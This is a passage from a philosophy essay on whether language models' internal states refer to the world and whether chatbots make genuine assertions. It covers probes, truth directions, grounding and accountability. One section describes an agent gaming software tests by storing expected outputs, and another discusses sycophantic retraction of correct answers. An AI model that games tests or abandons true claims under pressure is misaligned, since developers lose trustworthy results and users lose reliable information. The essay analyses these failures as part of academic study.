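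3. Find a sentence that the model gets wrong. Suppose it continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe reads "plural" here, the model may have got the subject's number wrong.
4. Change the activity until the probe reads "singular", again leaving the rest alone. If the model now writes "is", the wrong information caused the wrong verb.

If the probe had read "singular" at step 3, the information would have been right and the mistake would have happened later, when the model used it. The test can therefore distinguish two kinds of failure that look the same in the output. But it doesn't explain why "plural" counts as wrong. That requires the third condition, that training strengthened this pattern of activity because keeping track of the subject's number helps to predict the verb.

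We can imagine the same test for a city. Suppose a model writes that Toulouse is in Spain, and a probe reads a position south of the Pyrenees. If researchers shift that position north and the model then writes "France", this would be good evidence that the model had put Toulouse in the wrong place. But the result would be the same whether we describe the error as a mistake about where Toulouse is or about where texts say it is. According to teleosemantics, choosing between these descriptions requires looking at how training produced the state.

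### Can prediction be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply these ideas to what they call the *vector grounding problem*, which is whether anything connects a network's vectors with the world. They think Harnad's solution to the grounding problem was incomplete. He wanted to connect symbols to sensory representations, such as an image of a sheep, but this connects one representation to another without explaining what makes the image about sheep. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that the problem is about direct connections with things in the world, but thinks it remains unsolved.

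They think language models easily meet the information condition, because people's dealings with the world shaped the models' training text. The connection is indirect, but people can think about enriched uranium even though most have never been near it.

It is harder to show that a model's states have the function of carrying such information. In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Butlin argued that models like GPT-3 perform only linguistic tasks. If a training text reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", then "Rome" is the right prediction. Butlin thought a chatbot could be different because its job may depend on something besides language. For instance, a medical chatbot that decides which patients need urgent care does its job well only if it responds suitably to their illnesses.

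Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that prediction is the model's immediate, or *proximate*, function, but argue that it can serve an *ultimate* function that involves the world. A single fact can show up in many different sentences. A network could learn separately that Lyon is in France, that its residents vote in French elections and that a train from Lyon to Paris doesn't cross a border. It would be more efficient to keep track of where Lyon is and use that to predict all these sentences, so training should favour networks that do. Their best example is the Othello network with its internal board. They think this happens in ordinary language models only in limited areas, because most subjects don't have strict rules like a game's.

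This may explain why a network trained to predict text would carry information about Lyon, but it doesn't clearly show that doing so is the state's function. We have to mention flies to explain why the frog's state persisted, because only flies fed the frogs. But we can explain why a network's state persisted by saying that it helped to predict text. We have to mention Lyon to explain why the text had that pattern, but training would have strengthened the same state if everyone had written the same things about a city that didn't exist. So Butlin's objection seems strong when applied to pretraining alone.

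*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that models trained only on text may represent the world, but that a match between their states and the world isn't enough for this. Millière and Buckner explain that the system's success at its task must also depend on the match, which excludes accidental matches, which are easy to find. But if the task is to predict text, the match only has to help the model predict text.

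In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) thinks that the idea of a representation "hooking onto" one thing is too simple. For Rhee, people refer through a *referential profile*, which includes descriptions, memories, inferences and ways of accepting corrections. Models inherit part of this profile from text and store it in their weights, which lets them distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference. The profile helps explain which Paris a model is writing about, if it is writing about either. But the invented villages on the novelist's island also have profiles, so something else must connect a profile with a real place.

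### What raters reward

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on post-training. In their simplest example, raters compare pairs of a model's answers and judge only their accuracy. Training then makes the more truthful answer more probable and the other less probable.

For example, one answer may date the completion of the Eiffel Tower to 1889 and another to 1899. If the raters choose 1889, training strengthens whatever internal states led to that answer. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, those states persist because they carry information about the tower, and their success depends on the tower and not only on patterns in text. The model may still make many mistakes, since the argument depends on what the states are supposed to track, as it does for the predator alarm.

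Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that a relatively minor procedure should decide whether a model's states are about anything, since pretraining is what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are different things. A frog's brain can represent a fly without doing anything very impressive. This is a good reply, but it has a strange consequence if Butlin is right about pretraining. A base model may already have used its map of France to produce accurate sentences, yet the map would become about France only when raters started comparing answers, even if it hardly changed. Biology offers some precedent for this. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly, and they gained a new function when flight became part of the reason they persisted.

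A more serious objection is that raters reward answers they believe, which aren't always true. If most of them thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would strengthen the states that lead to the answer "Sydney". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the states of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that models have access to truths about the world only through people, who can easily distort those truths.

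In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats language models like the models that scientists build. Ruyant concludes that a language model as a whole represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed, and not the world directly.

These objections may prove too much, because they seem to apply to children as well. Parents correct a child's use of "dog" according to what they believe is a dog, and they are sometimes wrong, but we don't conclude that the child's thoughts are about her parents' opinions. Raters told to reward true answers would also stop approving "Sydney" if they looked up the answer, which suggests their verdicts are supposed to depend on the city.

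But the child can also look at the dog, be bitten by it, and find out that her parents were wrong. A model that learns only from verdicts has no other evidence to check them against. When raters judge accurately, the same states track both the facts and the raters' beliefs, so training can't select one function over the other. The history of post-training therefore supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's description, but it doesn't rule out the description in terms of human beliefs. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a model could understand things without having states that are directed at the world, so what models can do may not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

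### Swamp LLM

If content depends on history, two networks can be exactly alike even though only one of them represents anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with a case they call Swamp LLM. Developers train one model in the normal way and give another random weights that happen to be identical to the first model's. Both models give the same answers about Paris, but in Coelho Mollo and Millière's view only the first has states about Paris.

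They accept this result, which fits the case of Luke's message and the ants' tracks. They add that Swamp LLM could gain content fairly quickly if developers then trained it, because even a short period of selection would begin to give its states functions.

The example also shows a limit of probes. Researchers could find the same map of France in both networks, and the same intervention would move Toulouse from Spain to France. Interpretability researchers therefore can't determine from the weights alone whether the map is about France. They also need some knowledge of how the network came to be. This isn't a problem in practice, since nobody expects to come across Swamp LLM.

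### Truth directions

Some researchers have looked for a state that distinguishes true statements from false ones in general. They give a model a set of simple statements, record its internal activity, and train a probe to separate the true ones from the false ones. In a common version, the probe works like the ones for latitude and longitude and computes a weighted sum of the recorded values. If there were only three values, (2, −1, 4), and the weights were (1, 3, 0.5), the sum would be 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. A sum above zero might count as "true" and one below zero as "false". The weights define a direction in the space of the model's activity, which researchers call a *truth direction*.

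Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that popular probes of this kind didn't work well on new statements. According to Millière and Buckner, probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Random guesses would have been right about half the time, so the probes must have been detecting something that often led to the wrong answer. For instance, a probe that responds to the association between "Paris" and "France" would classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that their probes had learned to detect something like whether a sentence is simple, positive and might be found on Wikipedia.

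In other work from 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for treating an internal state as something like a belief:

- Accuracy: the state should track truth.
- Coherence: if a statement counts as true, its negation should count as false.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it produces its answers.

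They think that current methods don't meet this standard. But a probe's failure doesn't show that the model lacks such a state, because the probe may have picked the wrong direction. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would need. One reason for doubt, according to Millière and Buckner, is that a model's answers can change with the wording of the question.

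Keeling and Street extended these doubts to degrees of belief in 2025. They argue that we can't reliably measure a model's confidence by asking how confident it is, putting the same question to it many times, or reading the probabilities it assigns to tokens. For example, if a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 after "The capital of Australia is", this might reflect some confidence that Sydney is the capital. It might also reflect how often people make that mistake, or sentences that continue "Sydney, according to many tourists".

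To find out whether a direction follows truth or what people usually write, we need statements where these come apart:

| Statement | Do texts often assert it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in Sweden. | No | Yes |
| People use only a tenth of their brains. | Yes | No |
| Paris is in Sweden. | No | No |

A probe tested only on the first and last statements could be following either truth or frequent assertion. Truth and frequent assertion give different results on the other two. The negations that Levinstein and Herrmann used resemble the second and fourth rows, and their probes' results on those negations are evidence that the probes were not following truth.

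Passing this test wouldn't settle the matter either. Good reference books say that the claim about brains is a myth, so a direction that marked it as false might be tracking what careful texts assert rather than what is true. To tell these apart, we would need a case where even the most careful texts were wrong. One could train a model only on text from before some scientific discovery and see whether its truth direction agreed with the discovery. It probably wouldn't, but that wouldn't show that the model's states were only about text, because the scientists of the time were wrong too and their beliefs were still about the world.

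These experiments can therefore measure how accurate a model's states are, but not what they are about. Comparing the same model before and after post-training might be more useful. If rewarding accuracy gives states a new function, popular myths that a base model treats like facts should move to the "false" side, including myths that no rater checked. This would be evidence that training had selected for something more general than agreement with particular raters, though the model might still be relying on what careful writers say.

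### Cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. The CLIP model, for example, was trained to match images with their captions, and they doubt that this training gave its states any function beyond matching. As in the frog example, CLIP's states could be about patterns in pixels and words rather than the cats in the photographs.

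Other systems attach image-processing software to a trained language model without changing its weights. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, such a system inherits whatever content the language model had. The images add a connection between words and pictures but don't give the language model's states a new history. For the same reason, a language model doesn't gain new powers of reference just because other software uses its output to control a robot.

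Training a model on both seeing and acting could affect whether its states are about the world or only about its inputs. Looking back on *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer *vision-language-action* models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Developers train these models on images, language, recorded movements and the position of the robot's body. Some of the models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions with the right effect. If a state helps the robot grasp cups, for instance, the state's success depends on where the cups are.

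The strength of this example depends on how the robot is trained. A robot that learns only to copy recorded movements is in a similar position to a model that learns to copy text, because a movement counts as right if it matches the recording. If training also depends on whether the robot picks up the cup, the cup helps determine what gets corrected, as the fly did for the frogs.

In a comment on the 2026 piece, Wojciech Kryszak asks how this differs from a simple automatic controller. Engineers chose the internal states of a car's cruise control because those states help keep the car at the right speed, so the states would represent the car's speed. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they don't think that having content requires a mind or any understanding. But then a language model could pass their test and have states that are about the world only in the way a cruise control's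 are.

### When the program fails its test

A model that writes software can also get corrections that don't come from what people usually write. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt its actions. A coding agent can write a program, run tests and try again when one fails. Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers, but the agent has written "<" where it needed ">". Both versions look like ordinary code. The test fails because of what the program does when it runs, which Bender and Koller's imagined learner of Java never saw.

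The text of the feedback depends on how the program behaved. A defender of the channel argument will say that nothing has changed, because the feedback still arrives as text, as with the deleted file that a system can't open. But if developers use the test results to adjust the weights, training will strengthen states that track what programs do, and the correction won't depend on a rater's opinion.

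Training on software tests makes a better case for reference to the world than post-training by raters, but it covers less of the world. A software test is unlikely to fail because a model has put Toulouse in Spain. An agent that tries to book a train to Toulouse may get an error message, but the message comes from a database that people filled in. The agent's knowledge of Toulouse would still be second-hand, like most people's knowledge of uranium.

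A test can also reward the wrong thing. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, an agent can pass by storing the three sorted lists and returning the right one each time. The developers wanted a program that sorts, but if they reward every pass, training may strengthen states that help the model pass tests without doing the task. Raters can cause the same problem by rewarding answers that sound well informed. On a teleosemantic view, the states would be about whatever training selected them to track, unless the developers' intentions can also give them a function. Millière and Buckner allow that intentions might do this for some artificial systems.

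This kind of cheating doesn't support the channel argument, though. To store the right answers, the agent has to keep track of what the tests check, and the tests are files on a computer outside the network. Its states would be about something in the world, although not what the developers cared about.

Training may also produce states that don't match any human concept. In their 2026 piece, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien", because models learn under very different pressures from ours. A state that helps a model write about Paris might track a mixture of where the city is, how famous it is and what kinds of text mention it. The state would then not be about Paris in quite the way a person's thought is, even if the word "Paris" in the model's output referred to the city because of how English speakers have used it. Coelho Mollo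 and Millière also ask whether the part of an agent that has the content is the language model, a planning module or the whole arrangement of models and tools.

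## Whether models take part in the practice of assertion

Suppose Bob asks a chatbot about trains and it writes, "The last train to Toulouse leaves at nine." A use theorist can ask whether the chatbot has used the word "Toulouse" without first settling what the model's internal states are about. But "use" has two readings. On the *pattern reading*, a system uses a word if it puts the word where competent speakers would put it, including in sentences nobody has written before. On the *practice reading*, using a word also involves acting on what one says, giving reasons for it, taking it back when it turns out to be wrong, and being accountable to other people for it.

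If Ann had told Bob the same thing and he had missed his train, he could complain to her. She would probably apologise, explain that she had looked at the Sunday timetable, and stop telling people nine o'clock. On the practice reading, this is much of what makes her sentence a claim about a train, whereas on the pattern reading it has no bearing on whether she used her words meaningfully.

### The norms in the text

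The best case for the pattern reading comes from Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*. "This is a dog" means something and "tkr br drkg" doesn't, because a community has norms for using the first and none for using the second. His argument is roughly:

1. Words get their meaning from the norms of a community of speakers, which also settle what the words refer to.
2. People who observe these norms leave recognisable patterns in what they write.
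3. A model can represent these patterns and infer the norms from them.
4. So a model may pick up the meanings of words, and nobody has to connect the words to things for it.

Gubelmann thinks the symbol grounding problem arises from a theory of mind in which people think by manipulating inner symbols. Nobody uses those symbols in conversation, so it is unclear what gives them meaning. English words don't raise this problem because a community uses them. He also sees no reason to think that neural networks contain inner symbols, though he would reconsider if researchers found them.

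This works better for a model's words than for its internal states. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment in which a network learned to follow chains of assignments in small programs, such as "x is 3, y is x". The network used its vectors as a kind of memory and followed the same procedure whichever variables were involved. This is not an inner language, but it is closer to one than the purely associative device Gubelmann had in mind. One can also ask what a state is about even if it isn't a symbol, as with the frog's internal state.

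He also claims that the record of language models favours his theory. If meaning consisted of matching words to things, he says, there should be linguistic tasks that a model trained on text can't do, but models have kept succeeding at tasks that people thought were beyond them. He illustrates this by extending the octopus story with two islanders who talk only about fighting off bears with sticks. By listening to them, the octopus could learn how to advise A.

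This is a good answer to Bender and Koller's prediction, but a correspondence theorist doesn't have to make that prediction, because text contains so much information about how things are arranged. Someone can also infer a norm without being subject to it. A historian can work out from old documents which words bound a Roman to a contract, and can write a flawless contract herself, without promising anybody anything. Gubelmann leaves open whether models understand what they write.

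### What surrounds a text

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text*, Durt (2025) distinguishes a word's *co-text*, the text around it, from its *context*, which also includes the situation, the people involved, their purposes and the rest of the world they live in. The historian's contract lacks part of this context because it has no buyer, seller or court. Similarly, "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and the surrounding text may not show which. According to Durt, a language model works only with co-text, whereas Wittgenstein meant much more than co-text by "use".

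Durt is answering the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who argued that models learn meanings. In Manning's example, if someone tells you that a shehnai is like a traditional Indian oboe, the word has some meaning for you even if you have never seen or heard one. Manning concluded that to understand meaning is to understand networks of connections between words. Durt replies that the explanation helps you only because you already understand words like "Indian" and "oboe". A child can learn "cat" from a single example because cats, and people who point things out, are part of her life before she learns the word.

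Durt thinks models do more than parrot. People's writing is so closely tied to the rest of what they do that patterns in co-text can often replace the missing context, and they do this much better than almost anyone expected. He goes too far when he says that cameras and motors would only give a model more co-text. This repeats the channel argument, which would also apply to signals from the eye. But his distinction between co-text and context explains what is odd about the sentence on the train. The timetable, Bob's hurry and the empty platform are all context, and the model may have had none of them.

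In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan considers the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which a model completes with "Neil Armstrong". He says that we are really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a huge body of human text, and not who walked on the Moon. People, by contrast, share a world in which they can check what others tell them. Shanahan allows us to say that a model "knows" something, since we also say that a phone thinks we are on a different road, but he warns against forgetting that this is a convenient way of talking.

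Shanahan's translation of the question fits a base model better than a chatbot, because post-training optimises a chatbot for more than matching public text. But his broader point still holds. He denies that a bare model can believe things in the full sense, because it has no way to test its words against the world, and he allows that larger systems built around a model may come closer.

So accepting that meaning is use doesn't settle the matter. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) notes that one can read even Searle's objection as an argument from use, since he denies that the machine can enter into the relations with others that make words meaningful. On the practice reading, a speaker must meet several separate requirements, and models do better on some than on others.

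### Fitting a regularity and following a norm

A falling stone moves regularly, but it isn't following a rule and can't fall incorrectly. Schlangen (2022) raises a similar question about systems that researchers score against a dataset. Even a system with 100% accuracy would only have matched whatever the dataset implicitly encodes, and there are few subjects on which a single dataset is the final authority. He suggests that these systems don't participate in a practice where speakers respond to one another about what is right.

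Requiring a speaker to know the rules would be too strict. A child says "the keys are" without being able to state anything about plural subjects. On the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's account of such cases, which *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* applies to models, an organism can make the moves of a language-game "because of the system" of moves, without first learning a second language in which to state the rules. Something like this seems true of a model that has learned to keep track of singular and plural.

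Sellars also distinguished moves within a language from steps into and out of it. Going from "It's a sheep" to "It isn't a goat" is a move within the language. Saying "That's red" on seeing something red is a step in, and getting up after saying "I'll open the window" is a step out. A model that only completes text makes only moves within the language. An agent that writes "I'll delete the old file" and then deletes it takes something like a step out, and an agent that reports that a test has failed takes something like a step in. The text-only models in the older arguments therefore meet this demand less well than many systems now in use.

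### Giving reasons

Chatbots give reasons easily. If Bob asks one why the train leaves at nine, he will get an explanation, but it may have nothing to do with why the model wrote "nine".

Developers now train many models to write out steps before they answer, and this improves the answers. But Millière and Buckner cite 2025 studies in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was correct. Some models did better after training on steps that were invalid or made no sense. So the steps can evidently help without being good reasons. On the philosopher Paul Boghossian's demanding account, someone draws an inference only if they take their premises to support their conclusion. These results make it hard to say that the models did that.

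People don't meet such standards very reliably either. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, and a 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models. Another study found that a model had a general procedure for judging syllogisms, but that other parts of the network could override it when the conclusion conflicted with what the model had learned about the world. People fail in this way too, and we don't conclude from it that they never have reasons.

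Brandom's account also puts less weight on what goes on inside the speaker. When Ann says why she believes that Bob is in the library, she may be making up the reason on the spot, but it still commits her. If Carol shows that the reason is bad, Ann has to find another or withdraw the claim. By this standard, a chatbot's reasons should count if its claims depend on them in the same way. To find out whether they do, we have to see how the chatbot responds to objections.

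### Taking it back

Suppose a chatbot says, correctly, that Peano taught in Turin. One user answers "That's wrong" and gives no reason. Another says that a friend is sure it was Bologna. A third shows it what looks like a page from Bologna's staff records. A responsible speaker should keep the claim in the first case, probably keep it in the second, and look into it in the third. Chatbots sometimes give up correct answers just because a user objects, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

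A test of whether a chatbot's retractions track the facts has to include both true and false claims. In an invented example, a chatbot makes 100 false claims and 100 true ones, and a user objects to all of them without giving a reason. If the chatbot withdraws 90 of the false claims and 80 of the true ones, it is mostly giving way to the objections, and only the difference of 10 suggests that its retractions have anything to do with the facts. The retractions of a chatbot that withdrew 50 false claims and 5 true ones would track the facts much better.

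Even a justified retraction may not last. Once Ann learns that she misread the timetable, she won't give the next person the wrong time. When a chatbot accepts a correction, the correction becomes part of the text it is processing but doesn't change its weights. Unless the system stores the correction or developers use it in later training, the chatbot may repeat the mistake to another user. I think this is a bigger departure from human assertion than sycophancy. A person who gives in too easily is an unreliable witness, but someone who apologised sincerely for a false claim and then repeated it to everybody else would hardly seem to have retracted it.

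Speakers also tell each other how far to rely on what they say. "I'm certain" commits Ann to more than "I think so." A speaker is *well calibrated* if the claims she makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true about 80% of the time, and likewise for other levels. We can check a chatbot's calibration as we would a weather forecaster's, by comparing its stated confidence with its record. We can do this even if Keeling and Street are right to doubt that models have degrees of belief. Their point that chance affects what a model reports does matter, because a chatbot that reports 90% confidence in a claim today and 60% tomorrow gives Bob very little information.

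Besides being calibrated, a chatbot's confidence has to be higher for its true claims than for its false ones. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and labels every claim "70% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but the labels don't help Bob decide which claims to check. There is some evidence that models' confidence varies sensibly. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, models were less confident about the problems that people took longer to solve. However, a model could be sensitive to difficulty in this way and still be overconfident throughout.

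### Whom can Bob complain to?

Shanahan and two colleagues gave an example in 2023 of how little a chatbot's words may commit it to. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, which she tries to guess by asking yes-or-no questions. The chatbot says it has thought of something and answers her questions. When she gives up, it names an object. But if she regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, so it need not have had a particular object in mind. Shanahan and his colleagues suggest describing a chatbot as playing a part, in this case that of someone who has an object in mind.

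If a chatbot only plays someone who makes claims, perhaps it makes none itself, just as an actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage hasn't told the audience that there is a fire. But the audience knows it is watching a play, while Bob relies on the chatbot's answer and goes to the station. If the theatre really were on fire and the actor often worked true warnings into his lines, people would be right to ask whether he was only acting.

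*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that speech always creates commitments to particular people, and asks who takes them on when a chatbot speaks. The usual answer is that the chatbot is a proxy for someone else. For example, if a railway's chatbot gives Bob the wrong train time, the railway can owe him a refund. According to the paper, this answer doesn't close the responsibility gap. It is also weaker for a general chatbot that makes a claim about Peano, since nobody at the company has vouched for the claim, and perhaps nobody there has heard of him. The paper concludes that the responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak, or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility to include them.

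Floridi and colleagues would choose the first option. They distinguish taking part in norms from being used by people who take part in them, and they think that taking part requires experience, intentionality and accountability. The demand for experience seems too strong. We hold governments and companies to their promises and official statements, though a company doesn't experience anything. But a company acts through people, who can be embarrassed, sacked or sued, and it has money to pay compensation, while a chatbot has nothing comparable to lose.

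The philosopher Holger Lyre is more generous. According to *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games*, he distinguishes three kinds of grounding and thinks that models show at least basic evidence of all three. *Causal grounding* is a system's connection with things in the world, *functional grounding* is the role its states play inside it, and *social grounding* is its part in a community's use of language. The paper itself looks for social grounding in conversations. It says that when a user and a chatbot clear up a misunderstanding, they build the meaning together and share responsibility for it.

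Conversation gives a chatbot's words a larger place in human practice than a printed sign's, because people can question them and get an answer. But "shared responsibility" describes only part of what happens. Both parties can help to repair a misunderstanding, but only the user can suffer its consequences, such as being late for work. This social grounding may be enough for "Toulouse" in the chatbot's answer to refer to Toulouse, but it doesn't mean that the chatbot has told Bob when his train leaves.

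### Protecting the deer

Gubelmann himself thinks models don't make claims. He has argued separately that speaking is a kind of acting, that acting requires intentions, and that models have none. This is consistent with his view of grounding, because a sentence can have a meaning in English even if nobody has asserted it.

Gubelmann's test for intentions is whether we can distinguish a malfunction from a deliberately wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot's advice on hunting deer is so bad that you would never catch one. If a person had given it, we could ask whether he was ignorant or wanted to protect the deer. Gubelmann thinks this question makes no sense for a chatbot. Even a tendency to protect deer would only be another mechanism its makers had added, not a goal of its own. He contrasts chatbots with living things, down to single cells, which work to keep themselves going without anyone giving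 them the task.

The test is good, but I'm not sure models must fail it. Researchers could look for internal states that carry the correct advice while the model writes something else, then change the states connected with protecting deer to see whether the advice improves. If it did, the bad advice would differ from an ordinary malfunction in much the way he requires. He could still object that the goal came from outside, but people also get many goals from parents and teachers, and we don't usually think this makes their lies malfunctions.

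*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It argues that models can't grasp causal relations, that understanding other minds means grasping how beliefs and desires cause behaviour, and that nobody can perform a speech act without understanding other minds. Models do well on many tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but the paper attributes this to a different mechanism from the human one. The claim about speech acts is the most doubtful, because most three-year-olds in the coin studies failed standard tests about false beliefs, yet three-year-olds tell people things all the time. The claim about causal relations is also harder to defend for an agent that changes a line of code, runs the program and sees what happens.

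### The Eiffel Tower with a hat

Rhee builds a theory of reference on the idea that if we can't look into another person's mind, we have to judge from outside whether she is referring to something. I can't inspect your memories of Paris, and they are surely different from mine. I judge that you are talking about Paris because you tell it apart from other places, recognise it under different descriptions, accept corrections and keep talking about the same city. These are the parts of Rhee's referential profile that anyone can check, including in the derivative form that models inherit from text.

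Paris, France, and Paris, Texas, make a good test. Rhee uses them as illustrations and not as an experiment, but it is easy to see how the test would go:

- **Telling them apart.** A user writes, "We're driving from Dallas to Paris this afternoon." The chatbot should give directions in Texas and not mention a flight.
- **Recognising the same place again.** She adds that they had lunch under the Eiffel Tower with the red cowboy hat. Paris, Texas, has a small copy of the tower with just such a hat. The chatbot has to connect this with the town she is driving to, although most texts connect the Eiffel Tower with France.
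- **Accepting correction.** If it gets the town wrong and she says "I meant Texas", its later answers about the weather, the money and the language should all change. If she says that the French Paris is the capital of Germany, it should disagree.

Rhee explains how training could produce such abilities. Suppose the training text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and before the last word the model gives "France" a probability of 0.6, "Texas" 0.3 and "fashion" 0.1. Training raises the score of the word that came next in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to that word's probability. So the score for "France" goes up by 0.4 units, while the scores for "Texas" and "fashion" go down by 0.3 and 0.1. In a sentence about Dallas, the score for "Texas" may go up instead. Each example adjusts the scores of all the candidate words, and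 over many examples the model learns which contexts go with which Paris.

Rhee also points to experiments inside models. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The name reaches the model as several tokens, so it must have learned to treat them as one unit. In 2022 Dai and colleagues found units in BERT that helped it complete facts such as a country's capital, and changing the activity of these units affected how well it did this. Rhee concludes that models refer in their own way.

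The profile alone can't show this, since the villages on the novelist's island have profiles too. A word also doesn't need a good profile to refer, as Luke's "Peano" shows. Rhee accepts the externalist view that a history of use connects a word with a thing, and adds the profile to explain how a system picks the right thing in context. Dividing the explanation this way seems right, but it means that the history, rather than the profile, connects "Paris" with the real city.

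The public tests are more useful as evidence about speakers. We use them to tell whether Luke has any idea who Peano was, so it would be unfair to ignore them for a chatbot. But they may be weaker evidence about a chatbot, because it has learned from many texts in which people distinguish places and accept corrections, and it could pass by imitating them. Unusual combinations, like a cowboy hat on the Eiffel Tower, are therefore better tests, though they become less useful once many texts describe them.

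### Parents and raters

Children learn to take part in the practice of assertion as adults correct their use of words, and post-training by ratings can look like the same process. In both cases, someone who already knows the language approves of some uses and not others, and the learner changes without anyone stating a rule. Parents can judge by the facts, and so can the raters described in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Raters reward politeness as well as truth, but this doesn't set models apart from children, who at ages four to six also seem to confuse telling the truth with being good.

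The comparison fails in other ways. Besides being able to look at the animal, the child hears the right word when a parent says "No, that's a cat", whereas a rater who prefers one answer to another usually doesn't say what was wrong with the rejected one. The child also wants things, so if she asks for the dog and gets the cat, she has her own reason to sort out the words.

The most important difference is that the child can dispute a correction. She can say "But it barked!", and if she is right, her mother has to withdraw it. Before long she is correcting her little brother, and sometimes her parents. In Brandom's terms, she has begun to keep score herself. A chatbot can tell a user that he is wrong, and is often right to, but during training it can't dispute a rating, even a mistaken one.

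Developers could narrow some of these gaps by letting a model keep a record of what it has told people, carry corrections from one conversation to the next, and challenge a rating so that someone looks up the answer. Such a model could write to Bob the next day to tell him it had given him the wrong time, but he would still have to ask the railway or the developers to refund his ticket.
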